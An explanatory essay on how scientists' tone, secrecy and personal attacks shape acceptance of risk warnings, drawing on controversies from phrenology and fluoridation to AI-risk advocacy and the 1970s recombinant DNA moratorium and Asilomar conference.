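# How conduct in scientific controversies affects which risk arguments gain acceptance

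## Scientific controversies about risk and how they end

A scientific controversy is a disagreement about science or technology that lasts a long time or draws in many people. Some of the best-known controversies began with a risk argument, a claim that a technology or a line of research could cause serious harm. Whether people accept such a claim depends on more than whether it is true, and one factor may be the behaviour of the scientists who make the claim and of those who oppose it. Sociologists have studied these disputes since the 1970s, including those over nuclear power, pesticides and fluoride in drinking water. The same question about conduct now arises over artificial intelligence, where researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology could become.

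### Specialist disputes and public controversies

Most disputes in science stay among specialists. A small number of physicists argued for years over whether a detector had picked up gravitational waves, and few people outside the field noticed. Biologists similarly disagree over whether bees find food by reading each other's dances or by following odours. The sociologist Brian Martin writes in *The controversy manual* (2014) that a dispute becomes public when it involves non-scientists as well as scientists and reaches beyond journals and laboratories, often into government policy.

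A claim of danger draws more people into a scientific dispute, because those who might be harmed have a reason to care who is right. The US National Academies' *The Nature of Science-Related Public Controversies* (2017) describes the usual result. Officials, companies, journalists, celebrities and campaign groups join what had been an argument among scientists and a few onlookers. Values and interests become central to the debate, the public sees uncertainty (real or not), and the loudest voices make it hard to find out what the evidence is.

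Martin (2012), in *Controversies*, thinks it is too simple to divide a controversy about risk into a scientific question for experts and a social question for everyone else, because each part changes the other. A public dispute can affect which studies scientists undertake and which positions they can comfortably hold. The fluoridation debate has four main issues: benefits, risks, ethics, and who should decide. Leading partisans are either for or against fluoridation on all four, and Martin knows of none who says that it has minimal benefits and no risks. If people had judged each issue separately on the evidence, we would expect some of them to hold mixed positions.

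Risk makes the mixing worse. Analysts formally define a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, but most people also weigh dread, fairness and whether anyone can control the danger, as the National Academies committee noted. This limits how much new evidence can settle. Opponents of nuclear power took the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant as proof of the danger, while supporters could still point out that no member of the public had died in an accident at a civilian plant.

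### Conduct and uptake

Conduct means how the parties to a controversy behave. It covers tone, secrecy and personal attacks. Tone can range from what Martin calls a "dry-science style", which uses only data and logic, to vivid stories and open alarm. Secrecy means withholding data, methods or reasons that others need to check a claim. A personal, or ad hominem, attack criticises a speaker's character, motives or competence instead of the evidence.

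In three well-known controversies about risk, researchers who spliced genes in the 1970s made their own worries public, the nanotechnology pioneers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley quarrelled in print over whether molecular machines could work, and climate scientists had their private emails leaked.

Ian Mitroff interviewed leading scientists who were arguing about Moon rocks and found that even prestigious ones used abusive language about colleagues with different ideas. Campaigners readily explain disagreement by their opponents' failings. *Why do some controversies persist despite the evidence*, in The Conversation, gives the examples of ignorance, lying and being in someone's pay. Still, strong criticism is an ordinary part of research and need not lead to a claim's rejection. Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, found that papers which attract published critical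 comments have high scientific impact. This is probably because important papers attract critics. Impact also measures attention rather than agreement. Cold fusion, for example, received plenty of attention before physicists rejected it.

Agreement with a risk argument is best called uptake, meaning acceptance by a specific audience, as shown by what its members do or say they believe. The audience must be specified because one audience can accept an argument that another rejects.

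- Adjacent experts are the scientists in the established field closest to the claim. They show uptake when they say they find the danger plausible, or start doing research on it. Outsiders tend to follow their verdict.
- The public shows it in surveys, and sometimes in votes, purchases or protest.
- Funders show it when they pay for work on the danger.
- Governments show it in rules, treaties and official inquiries. They may act on a warning that their own experts doubt, or ignore one that the experts accept.

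Conduct that pleases one of these audiences may put off another. According to Martin, scientists who campaign in public use their scientific standing to win credibility with the public, but often lose standing among their colleagues. His example is the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose television fame led other scientists to think less of his research. Martin is generalising from cases he has observed, and he says the subject needs much more systematic study.

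### Norms, boundaries and the core set

Scientists have a professional code against which others can judge their conduct. The American sociologist Robert Merton summed it up in four norms. "Communism" means that findings belong to everyone, so researchers publish them. Universalism means that a claim faces the same tests whoever makes it, so an unknown clerk's theorem counts for as much as a professor's. Disinterestedness means that researchers put the finding ahead of private gain, which is why a drug's manufacturer is a poor choice as the sole judge of its safety. Organised scepticism means that the community examines every claim before accepting it, as referees do with papers submitted to a journal.

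Secrecy plainly violates the norm of communism, and personal attacks violate universalism. Tone is harder to classify, because organised scepticism permits and even requires blunt criticism, but an alarmed or campaigning tone may make a scientist seem less disinterested.

Scientists do not necessarily live by these norms. Historians who thought they did used to treat controversies as petty lapses with no bearing on serious work, according to *Routine Controversies* (2012), a study of mathematical challenges in the seventeenth century. From the 1980s, many historians took the opposite view and studied controversies to learn how scientists establish truths. The sociologist Michael Mulkay suggested that the norms work less as rules than as a vocabulary scientists use to describe themselves to outsiders. Even if he is right, the norms affect how a warning is received, because an audience can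 hold a speaker to standards that members of the speaker's profession claim to follow but do not always keep.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, took Mulkay's idea further. He used the term "boundary work" for scientists' practice of attributing chosen qualities to science to mark some people or claims as outside it. He found that scientists do this to extend their authority, shut out rivals or protect their independence. The physicist John Tyndall, for example, sought to extend scientists' authority in Victorian England by contrasting science with religion.

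Controversies that end with one side shut out are the most instructive about conduct. Phrenologists claimed to read character from the bumps on the skull. In 1803 the *Edinburgh Review* called their doctrine "trash, despicable trumpery", and Edinburgh's anatomists agreed. They and their allies accused the phrenologists of religious ambition, vagueness, and bypassing experts to appeal to popular opinion. George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, was refused a university chair and a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

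Combe's critics used insults and exclusion, but they also had evidence. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men, and found it larger in women. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Because the critics combined abuse with refutation, it is hard to tell how much their conduct affected the outcome, as is usual in historical cases. Gieryn also reports that physiological psychology later absorbed some phrenological ideas, while Combe himself remained outside the scientific community.

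Boundary work that defends scientists' independence is the kind most relevant to risk. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences responded to fears that open research was helping the Soviet military. The panel distinguished basic university research from the technology that others build from it, and attributed the problem to the technology. A warning that research itself is dangerous challenges that distinction. If the experiment is the hazard, scientists cannot blame whoever uses the result, so they have a professional motive to resist the warning whatever its merits.

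Inside science, the scientists actively working on a disputed question decide it. The British sociologist Harry Collins called them the core set. His main case was the gravitational-wave dispute. Physicists could not tell whether a detector worked until they knew whether it ought to be finding waves, and they could not know that without a working detector. Experiment alone could not resolve this circularity, so the physicists also relied on their judgments of one another's skill and reliability.

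Specialists in a core set often understand that a published claim is flawed without anyone saying so in print. Collins remarked that trouble comes from people who have not learned the group's way of reading the literature, and *The Missing Memristor* (2012) applies this to a disputed electronic component. The paper argues that the specialists in that case may not have cared enough to rebut the claim. In risk arguments too, silence from the experts may mean that they agree, that they think the warning absurd, or that they have other things to do. When nobody has built the technology yet, it may also be unclear who belongs to the core set, and the argument about membership becomes a form of boundary work.

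### Kinds of closure

Closure is the end of a controversy. The philosophers Engelhardt and Caplan edited the standard book on it, *Scientific Controversies* (1987), which examines four disputes: whether the drug Laetrile works against cancer, whether homosexuality is a disease, how to set safety standards at work, and whether to use nuclear energy. In one chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp treats closure as an outcome and points out that a controversy can end without anyone resolving it. The book's contributors distinguish several ways that happens.

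- Sound argument ends a dispute when the evidence convinces informed people. Physicists gave up N-rays, a supposed new radiation, when other laboratories could not find them.
- Consensus ends it when the community comes to share a view, whether or not the case is sound. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades and then accepted a version of it in the 1960s, so their earlier agreement had settled on the wrong answer.
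- Procedure ends it when a body with authority rules on the matter. In 1974 members of the American Psychiatric Association voted to uphold the removal of homosexuality from its list of mental disorders.
- Negotiation ends it on terms that each side can live with, as when employers and unions agree on a limit for a chemical in workplace air.
- Natural death is loss of interest. Nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the climate, burst on the scene in the 1980s and then faded from view.

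Of these kinds of ending, only sound argument depends on whether the claim is true. A warning that has died a natural death may still be correct. Conduct can also affect each kind of ending differently. A reputation for honesty may help a negotiator a great deal but make no difference to whether a laboratory can find N-rays.

### Four ways to explain the outcome

Scholars disagree about what counts as explaining why one side won a controversy. Martin sorts their studies into four approaches, and the dispute over vitamin C and cancer shows how much these approaches differ. From the 1970s, the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control or relieve cancer. Two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, found no benefit.

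A positivist analyst starts by accepting the orthodox scientific verdict. If doctors have rejected a treatment, for example, the analyst explains the rejection by the trial results, and turns to psychology, culture or vested interest only to explain why some people still believe in the treatment.

The group politics approach treats the dispute as a contest between coalitions. Pauling had the health-food industry and the holistic health movement behind him, and his opponents had the National Cancer Institute and most cancer researchers. On this view, the side that makes more and better use of money, allies, status and scientific authority wins.

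Constructivists examine the science itself. They follow a rule called symmetry, which says that the analyst must explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. They ask why the Mayo researchers designed the trials as they did, whether the design tested what Pauling and Cameron had claimed, and how the medical community came to treat the results as final.

A social structural analyst explains a controversy by lasting patterns of power, such as class, the state or the professions. Vitamin C is cheap, nobody can patent it, and patients can take it without a doctor. On this account, the medical profession and the drug industry had reason to end the controversy over it.

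Each approach has a weakness. Positivists never examine the winners, and have to start again if the orthodox view changes. Constructivists claim neutrality, but treating both sides alike tends to make the weaker one more credible. Structural categories are often too broad to explain why a particular dispute went as it did. The rule of symmetry is still worth keeping when studying conduct, even if the analyst thinks (as most doctors do) that the trials were right, because an analyst who looks for bad behaviour only among the losers will always associate it with losing.

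### Whom to trust and what to believe

People outside a field can seldom check a technical claim for themselves. In 1818 Combe told his audiences to judge phrenology by their own observations of nature, and Hamilton answered that an untrained public could not see the finer points. Hamilton's view better describes how most people manage. Gieryn argues in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* that when scientific claims reach courtrooms and living rooms, people use rough mental "maps" of what counts as science to decide whom to believe. They choose a source first and then accept its claim. Conduct matters here because even a reader who cannot follow a climate model can notice that a scientist has hidden data or insulted a critic.

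Looking for trusted experts is a sensible shortcut, but others can exploit it. The rhetoric scholar Leah Ceccarelli, in *Controversy over uncertainty*, discusses "manufactured" controversies, in which interest groups stage a scientific dispute for the public although the experts hardly disagree. An audience that looks for trusted experts then finds some on each side.

A study of conduct has to measure both trustworthiness, which is an audience's rating of a speaker's expertise, integrity and goodwill, and message credibility, which is its rating of how believable the claim is. The two often rise and fall together, but either can influence the other. The National Academies committee reported that people whose beliefs are challenged may dismiss the credibility of whoever corrects them. Low trust in a speaker can therefore result from rejecting the claim instead of causing the rejection. Trust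 can also fall without reducing belief. A listener may think a scientist is rude and still believe the claim, particularly if other experts say the same thing.

Changing a survey question slightly can reveal what a single measure misses. In a 2012 American survey, 48 percent of one group answered "true" to the statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. A second group saw the same statement preceded by "according to the theory of evolution", and 74 percent answered "true". Many people evidently knew what scientists think about evolution but didn't believe it themselves. The survey did not ask about trust in any particular speaker, but the same caution applies, because someone who says a scientist is competent and honest has not said whether they believe the scientist's warning.

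## Three views of how much conduct matters

People who worry about artificial intelligence have argued for years over how to warn others about it. Some think restraint makes the experts whose judgment counts more likely to listen. Others think plain alarm works better, because a calm warning sounds insincere. A third group thinks conduct makes little difference, and that interests, institutions, events and evidence determine which warnings people accept.

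### Restraint earns a hearing

The case for restraint starts with the power of adjacent experts, who train students, referee grant applications and sit on hiring committees. If a campaigner with a warning about a risk insults these experts, or goes to the newspapers before doing any technical work they could examine, they have a personal reason to think the warning foolish, and they tell their students to stay away from it. Without students or grants, the technical work never gets done, and its absence seems to prove the experts right. Journalists and officials who consult the same experts are told there is nothing to worry about. Luke Muehlhauser describes molecular nanotechnology in roughly these terms in his case studies of young research fields.

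In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) applied the argument to AI. Critch, who put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 percent, still asked readers to be nice to people they disagree with. His cautionary example was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, whose views he had once found thoughtful. As Critch remembers it, numerous safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020. Critch thinks LeCun's public opinions about the danger later became much poorer, and that many of those advocates share the blame. This is one person's impression, and LeCun also worked for a company heavily invested in AI, so the rudeness may have had no effect.

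Critch also thought that critics were too hard on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and he was mainly concerned about the incentives this created. OpenAI had released products that anybody could try and had talked openly about the risks, which made it easier to attack than quieter rivals. If the most forthcoming company attracts the most criticism, he argued, the others learn to say less. One reader answered that OpenAI deserved little credit for revealing a danger it had helped create. Critch still favored strict regulation, and proposed that regulators ban Microsoft from deploying AI models at scale.

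*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay from early 2026, describes a different harm. It defines promoting enmity as drawing attention to hostility between groups in a way that makes the hostility more likely. Its public example is a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has warned of an AI catastrophe since the 2000s. Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. The essay warns that groups who expect others to destroy them may stop looking for deals that would benefit both, and become readier to use powerful AI against each other. This argument concerns the danger itself, since such a warning could make the world less safe even if Hegseth believed all of it. One of the essay's readers addressed whether people accept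 risk arguments, saying that AI researchers who do not think of themselves as evil are less likely to listen to people who call them evil.

Advocates of restraint often cite environmentalism as a movement that went wrong. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, said that environmentalists "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power, and that they obstructed clean energy and genetically modified rice. He asked his audience to take this at about 80 percent strength. Even then, the claim about climate change is hard to accept, since people were burning coal and oil long before anyone opposed a reactor. He did credit the movement with getting money into solar power. He fears that AI safety campaigners will do similar damage, for instance by restricting openly available models that researchers need to study the inner workings of AI systems.

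The comparison with environmentalists is awkward for the restraint view, because they gained wide acceptance, changing public opinion and getting laws passed. Ngo's complaint is about what they did with that success. To connect the complaint with conduct, Ngo would have to show that a movement which antagonises engineers ends up with worse policies because no engineers are left to advise it, which seems plausible but which he does not show.

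### Plain alarm works

The case for showing alarm is that listeners who cannot check a claim judge it by whether the speaker acts like someone who believes it. Someone who expected everybody to die would presumably be frightened, say so, and demand drastic action. When a speaker instead describes the danger calmly and asks for minor administrative measures, listeners conclude that the speaker either doesn't believe the claim or has another motive.

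Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued along these lines in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He wrote that people are good at reading social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief invites others to treat it as shameful. He described a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest statement any of them made was that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which might wipe out humanity and could start to emerge in as little as three years.

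Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had found the bill's mildness "fishy" and taken it for an attempt to shield big companies from competition, because people who truly expected extinction would not ask for annual reports. He concedes that the outcome fits both readings and so supports neither.

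The responses to the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are better evidence. Before publication, they asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Most people who work in AI declined to comment. Blunt alarm therefore won support from outsiders but little from adjacent experts, whom advocates of restraint most want to reach. Soares also says that by courage he means the content of a warning, not its tone, and that arrogance can cause a backlash, so a polite person could follow both his advice and Critch's.

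Events in late 2026 gave his account of listeners some support. When a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, many readers did not believe the claim. Goedecke reports in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that some called it a publicity campaign or a way to raise share prices, and that others said anyone who really thought this would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

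Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, blamed their tone. One example was the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in a long and careful post that he saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI would end normal life for his readers within a year, through death, enslavement or war. Wennerberg contrasted him with Stop AI, a protest group whose members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and whom nobody suspects of pretending. But Wennerberg also thought the protesters seemed "a little bit mad". Visible fear can convince an audience that a speaker is sincere without convincing them that the speaker is right.

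Alarm may also work by getting attention. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk. If he is right, organisations that worry about respectability are working on the wrong problem. The protest group PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, gives a similar reason for demonstrating. Its *Theory of Change* says the subject is new enough for even small protests to get good coverage.

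MIRI has the same goal. MIRI (2024) set out to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and described candour as a way to move ideas into the "Overton window", the range of positions that people regard as respectable. But its staff also care about their reputation for accuracy. One of them wrote in MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not."

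### Radical flanks

Confrontation might even help people who take no part in it. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect a movement's extreme wing has on its moderates. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his study of donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, in which radical action appeared to increase support for moderate groups. But donation records cannot establish whether the radical action or the support came first, since a group may turn radical because a moderate rival is already winning.

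Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 participants in all. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group whose description never changed. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately. In the animal rights experiment, the first group's members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured blood on meat trucks, and they wanted either kinder farming or no animal products at all.

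A radical group's tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in one about climate. Dividing each difference by the spread of the scores gives an effect size (d) of about 0.14 in both, where 0.2 counts as small. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. The moderates seem to gain support because a group that lobbies and holds rallies looks reasonable next to people who throw stones, and readers identify with it more.

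Radical demands had almost no such effect. This matters for the alarm view, because campaigners often hope that a call to shut down AI will make a milder law look moderate. These experiments suggest that an extreme demand made calmly does not do this. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured a positive result, since participants read about the two groups one after the other. In real life, opponents can tell the public that the groups are the same.

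Later research on climate protest is divided:

- Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a British study by Ostarek and colleagues in which support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent around a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil. The fund supports climate activism, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.
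- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment on 8,001 French citizens that found no benefit to moderates. Reading about extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop.
- Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their support for the protesters' goals. Nylund and colleagues similarly found no loss of support for the wider cause, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).
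- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, showed people real British news articles about disruptive protests. The preliminary results are in the title.

Most of these studies find that the activists themselves become less popular. Some campaigners think this is unimportant. *Explaining the joke pausing is the way* argues that a person who says "I support the cause but hate the methods" has approved of the only thing that matters. A critic replied that this person may have supported the cause before the protest and may support it less now. The critic cited *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which counts inflammatory rhetoric among extreme tactics. Earlier research had shown that such tactics gain publicity, but in the paper's three experiments they reduced popular support for the cause.

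AI protest has a moderate and a radical wing. PauseAI told Transformer, for *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, that Stop AI's founders set up their own group because PauseAI would not let them take illegal direct action. The moderates cannot count on the public to distinguish between the two. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the man police arrested had written online about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people familiar with AI quickly condemned the attack, but many others seemed thrilled by it.

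### Conduct is secondary

People in the group politics tradition, who treat a controversy as a contest between coalitions, would say that both camps exaggerate how much manners matter. In *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, Campanario and Martin (2004) asked dozens of well-qualified scientists who reject theories such as relativity or the Big Bang how they get a hearing. Campanario and Martin hardly mention tone when they explain why such scientists usually fail.

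On one view, concerns about careers and time lead scientists to ignore outsiders' ideas, however courteously the outsiders ask. The astronomer Tom Van Flandern, himself a dissenter, asked several colleagues what it would mean to them if an alternative to their favourite theory won, and all of them said they would leave the field. A busy scientist would also need days to examine an outsider's idea properly, and most of the credit would go to the outsider if the idea turned out to be right, so ignoring it is the sensible choice. These explanations come largely from the dissenters themselves, and most physicists would add that the dissenters' theories are wrong.

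Few of the dissenters came under attack, and Campanario and Martin think this is probably because few were prominent enough to seem threatening. If that is right, abuse is partly a sign that a challenge is gaining ground, and people who blame the outcome of a dispute on its bitterness may be mistaking an effect for a cause.

The same reasoning applies to AI, and even protest groups accept some of it. PauseAI says that 86 percent of AI researchers think the problem of controlling AI is real and important, and that most of the public wants slower development. It attributes the lack of a pause mainly to a race in which no company or country wants to fall behind, and it thinks even politicians who understood the danger might refuse to slow down. Its British branch expects AI progress, more than its own persuasion, to be "the primary driver of our growth," according to a passage quoted in a discussion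 of *One year of PauseAI UK*. Critch, though concerned about manners, also thought the release of products like ChatGPT had done much to alert the public.

On this view, tone isn't needed to explain why SB 1047 failed. Large AI companies opposed the bill, and California's economy depends on such companies. The drafter and Soares each blamed the wording because it was the part they could have changed. Hindsight encourages such explanations, since most controversies include some rude or foolish behaviour that people can blame for a defeat.

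A weakness of this view is that it can explain any outcome. Its defenders can point to the evidence when experts accept a warning and to vested interests when experts reject it. Testing the view would require predicting which interests will prevail, or finding cases with similar interests and evidence but different conduct. The view also treats interests as fixed, when conduct can change them. For example, a researcher whom campaigners have called a murderer now has an interest in the campaigners being wrong.

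### Persuasion without regard to truth

A further objection to all advice about what works is that the same methods may work equally well for false claims. An advocate could write ten versions of a warning, test them on an audience and keep whichever changes the most minds. Nothing in this procedure depends on whether the warning is true, and a tobacco company could use it equally well to reassure smokers. If a method changes minds equally often whether a claim is true or false, a change of mind is no evidence for the claim.

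*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) recommends judging work on AI governance "by minds moved, not by clever papers." *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* distinguishes persuasion, which tries to change beliefs, from framing, which changes how much weight people give to the beliefs they have. It favours framing because persuasion works badly on people who know a subject well. But when knowledgeable people resist an argument, that is also a reason to check whether it is correct. Experiments that compare messages, and surveys of which essays machine-learning researchers like to read, don't provide that check when advocates use them to choose what to say.

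The objection also applies to restraint. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* suggests that even people who never lie can choose how often, and where, to mention hostility. A reader replied that the relationship between Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went well beyond ordinary competition. Some plans for governing AI assume that such leaders can cooperate, and if everyone is too tactful to say when they can't, the planners will rely on a false assumption.

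The best reply is that advocates can decide what is true before they decide how to say it. A true warning can fail because it is boring or obscure, so advocates who ignore presentation give an advantage to opponents who don't. Some ways of presenting claims also favour true ones. An advocate who publishes the data and says what would prove the warning wrong takes a bigger risk if the warning is false, which pushes the ratio above one. But a careful selection of true statements can mislead people as much as a lie, so the reply holds only for advocates who also report the facts that count against them.

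### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to four questions. Few of their holders have spelled out every answer, but each view's mechanism implies one.

| Question | Restraint | Plain alarm | Conduct is secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did conduct decide past cases? | Often. With equally good evidence, warnings did better when scientists won over adjacent experts before seeking publicity. | Often. Stark warnings spread, and mild ones went unnoticed. | Rarely. Winners and losers behaved about equally badly. |
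| Does tone change belief? | Aggression and alarm reduce belief, especially among experts. | Calm, hedged wording reduces belief, because listeners doubt that the speaker means it. | A little, and briefly. Existing opinions and loyalties matter more. |
| Do personal attacks work? | No. They turn the target and the target's colleagues into opponents. | Sometimes. They can draw attention and rouse supporters even if the attacker becomes less popular. | They work for the side that already has more institutional power. |
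| Does secrecy cost credibility? | Yes, if it stops experts from checking a claim. Keeping quarrels private does no harm. | Yes, and hiding one's real fears costs as much as hiding data. | Only if opponents have the means to expose it and a reason to do so. |

The restraint and alarm views could both be right about different audiences, one about adjacent experts and the other about the public, as the responses to Soares's book suggest. It would count against the restraint view if experts in a field accepted a warning from people who had spent years insulting them. It would count against the alarm view if stark messages convinced listeners that the speaker was sincere without making them more worried. The view that conduct is secondary would be hard to defend if two groups made the same case on the same evidence, and the politer one got lasting research money or a law while the other got nothing.

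## Recombinant DNA: a warning raised by the researchers themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s researchers in California found an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence and leaves sticky ends, so any two pieces cut this way will join. They could splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the gene as it multiplied. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that a strain carrying a toxin gene, resistance to antibiotics or part of a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

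### From a phone call to a public letter

The first warning was a blunt private telephone call in 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack as later calling the idea a "pre-Hiroshima condition". (Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH, from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for the rules that followed.) Berg was annoyed and argued back, but he consulted other colleagues, most of whom also disliked the idea, and put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

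Andrew Lewis, a junior virologist at NIH, had less success that summer. He did not want to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and then director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him at a meeting and listed ways to force him to hand over the viruses. Lewis sent samples the next month. NIH later had recipients sign a safety agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. Lewis's request was modest and he knew the viruses well, but he was too junior to insist on it.

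Researchers first raised the warning as a group in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal research meeting. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, then asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Soll, to make time to discuss the dangers. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. A smaller majority voted to publish the request.

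The chairs worded their letter carefully. In one version, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that some hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. In the published version, they wrote that some might prove hazardous, and added that the experiments could advance knowledge and medicine. Edward Ziff, one of the two who had asked for the discussion, was equally cautious with general readers. The Spectator (1973) reported that he was "at pains to point out" that the risks were hypothetical.

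The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then scientists were writing to Stanford for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Seven scientists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 and decided to ask for a halt. When Cohen learned that a committee without a plasmid expert was about to restrict his field, he threatened to publish his own letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead, then added Boyer and two more Stanford scientists.

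The Berg letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They said that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay some worthwhile research.

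The signers deliberately kept their request small. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI (Grace, 2015), quotes David Baltimore, a virologist on the committee, explaining why. The argument against those experiments was vaguer, and he thought pressing it would make the whole statement harder to accept.

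Some colleagues complained anyway. Ephraim Anderson, a British authority on gut infections, wished the committee had expressed itself "less pompously". Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, thought it had underrated some dangers. He stopped his own experiments of the first type and sent hundreds of scientists a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the halt.

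### The Asilomar conference

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg drew up the final guest list. About 150 people came, some 60 of them from outside the United States, and nearly all were molecular biologists.

Baltimore told the participants at the start that the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons were off the agenda. He thought the first would bring in values and politics and confuse the technical discussion. Berg later explained that the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. One working group disagreed. It wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest danger and called for a treaty to prohibit it.

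Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. They could tape the sessions for their own use but not broadcast the recordings. President Nixon had resigned over the Watergate cover-up only six months earlier, and Sydney Brenner, a British-based biologist on the organising committee, recalled that everybody was worried about seeming to hide something. Brenner alone voted to make the reporters switch off their recorders if a speaker wanted the official tape stopped. Berg thought the reporters' presence kept Asilomar from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". The embargo also let the scientists finish arguing before anyone outside could join in.

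The arguments were much ruder than the Berg letter. After one working group proposed detailed restrictions, Anderson demanded a show of hands from members with experience handling epidemic organisms. The group sheepishly admitted that it had too little, and he went on to criticise its grammar. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for the moratorium to end. Singer immediately stood to ask what had changed in six months.

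Lewis had more influence here than in 1971. The working group on animal viruses first proposed letting most experiments go ahead under existing safety rules for tumour viruses. Lewis alone refused to sign, and wrote a one-page minority report asking colleagues to wait for safer ways of carrying the DNA. A day later the whole group signed an amended report that was closer to his position. By then Brenner had won support for "biological containment", crippling the bacteria so they would die outside the laboratory. Berg thought this idea changed many minds because it gave scientists a way to reduce the danger and get on with their work.

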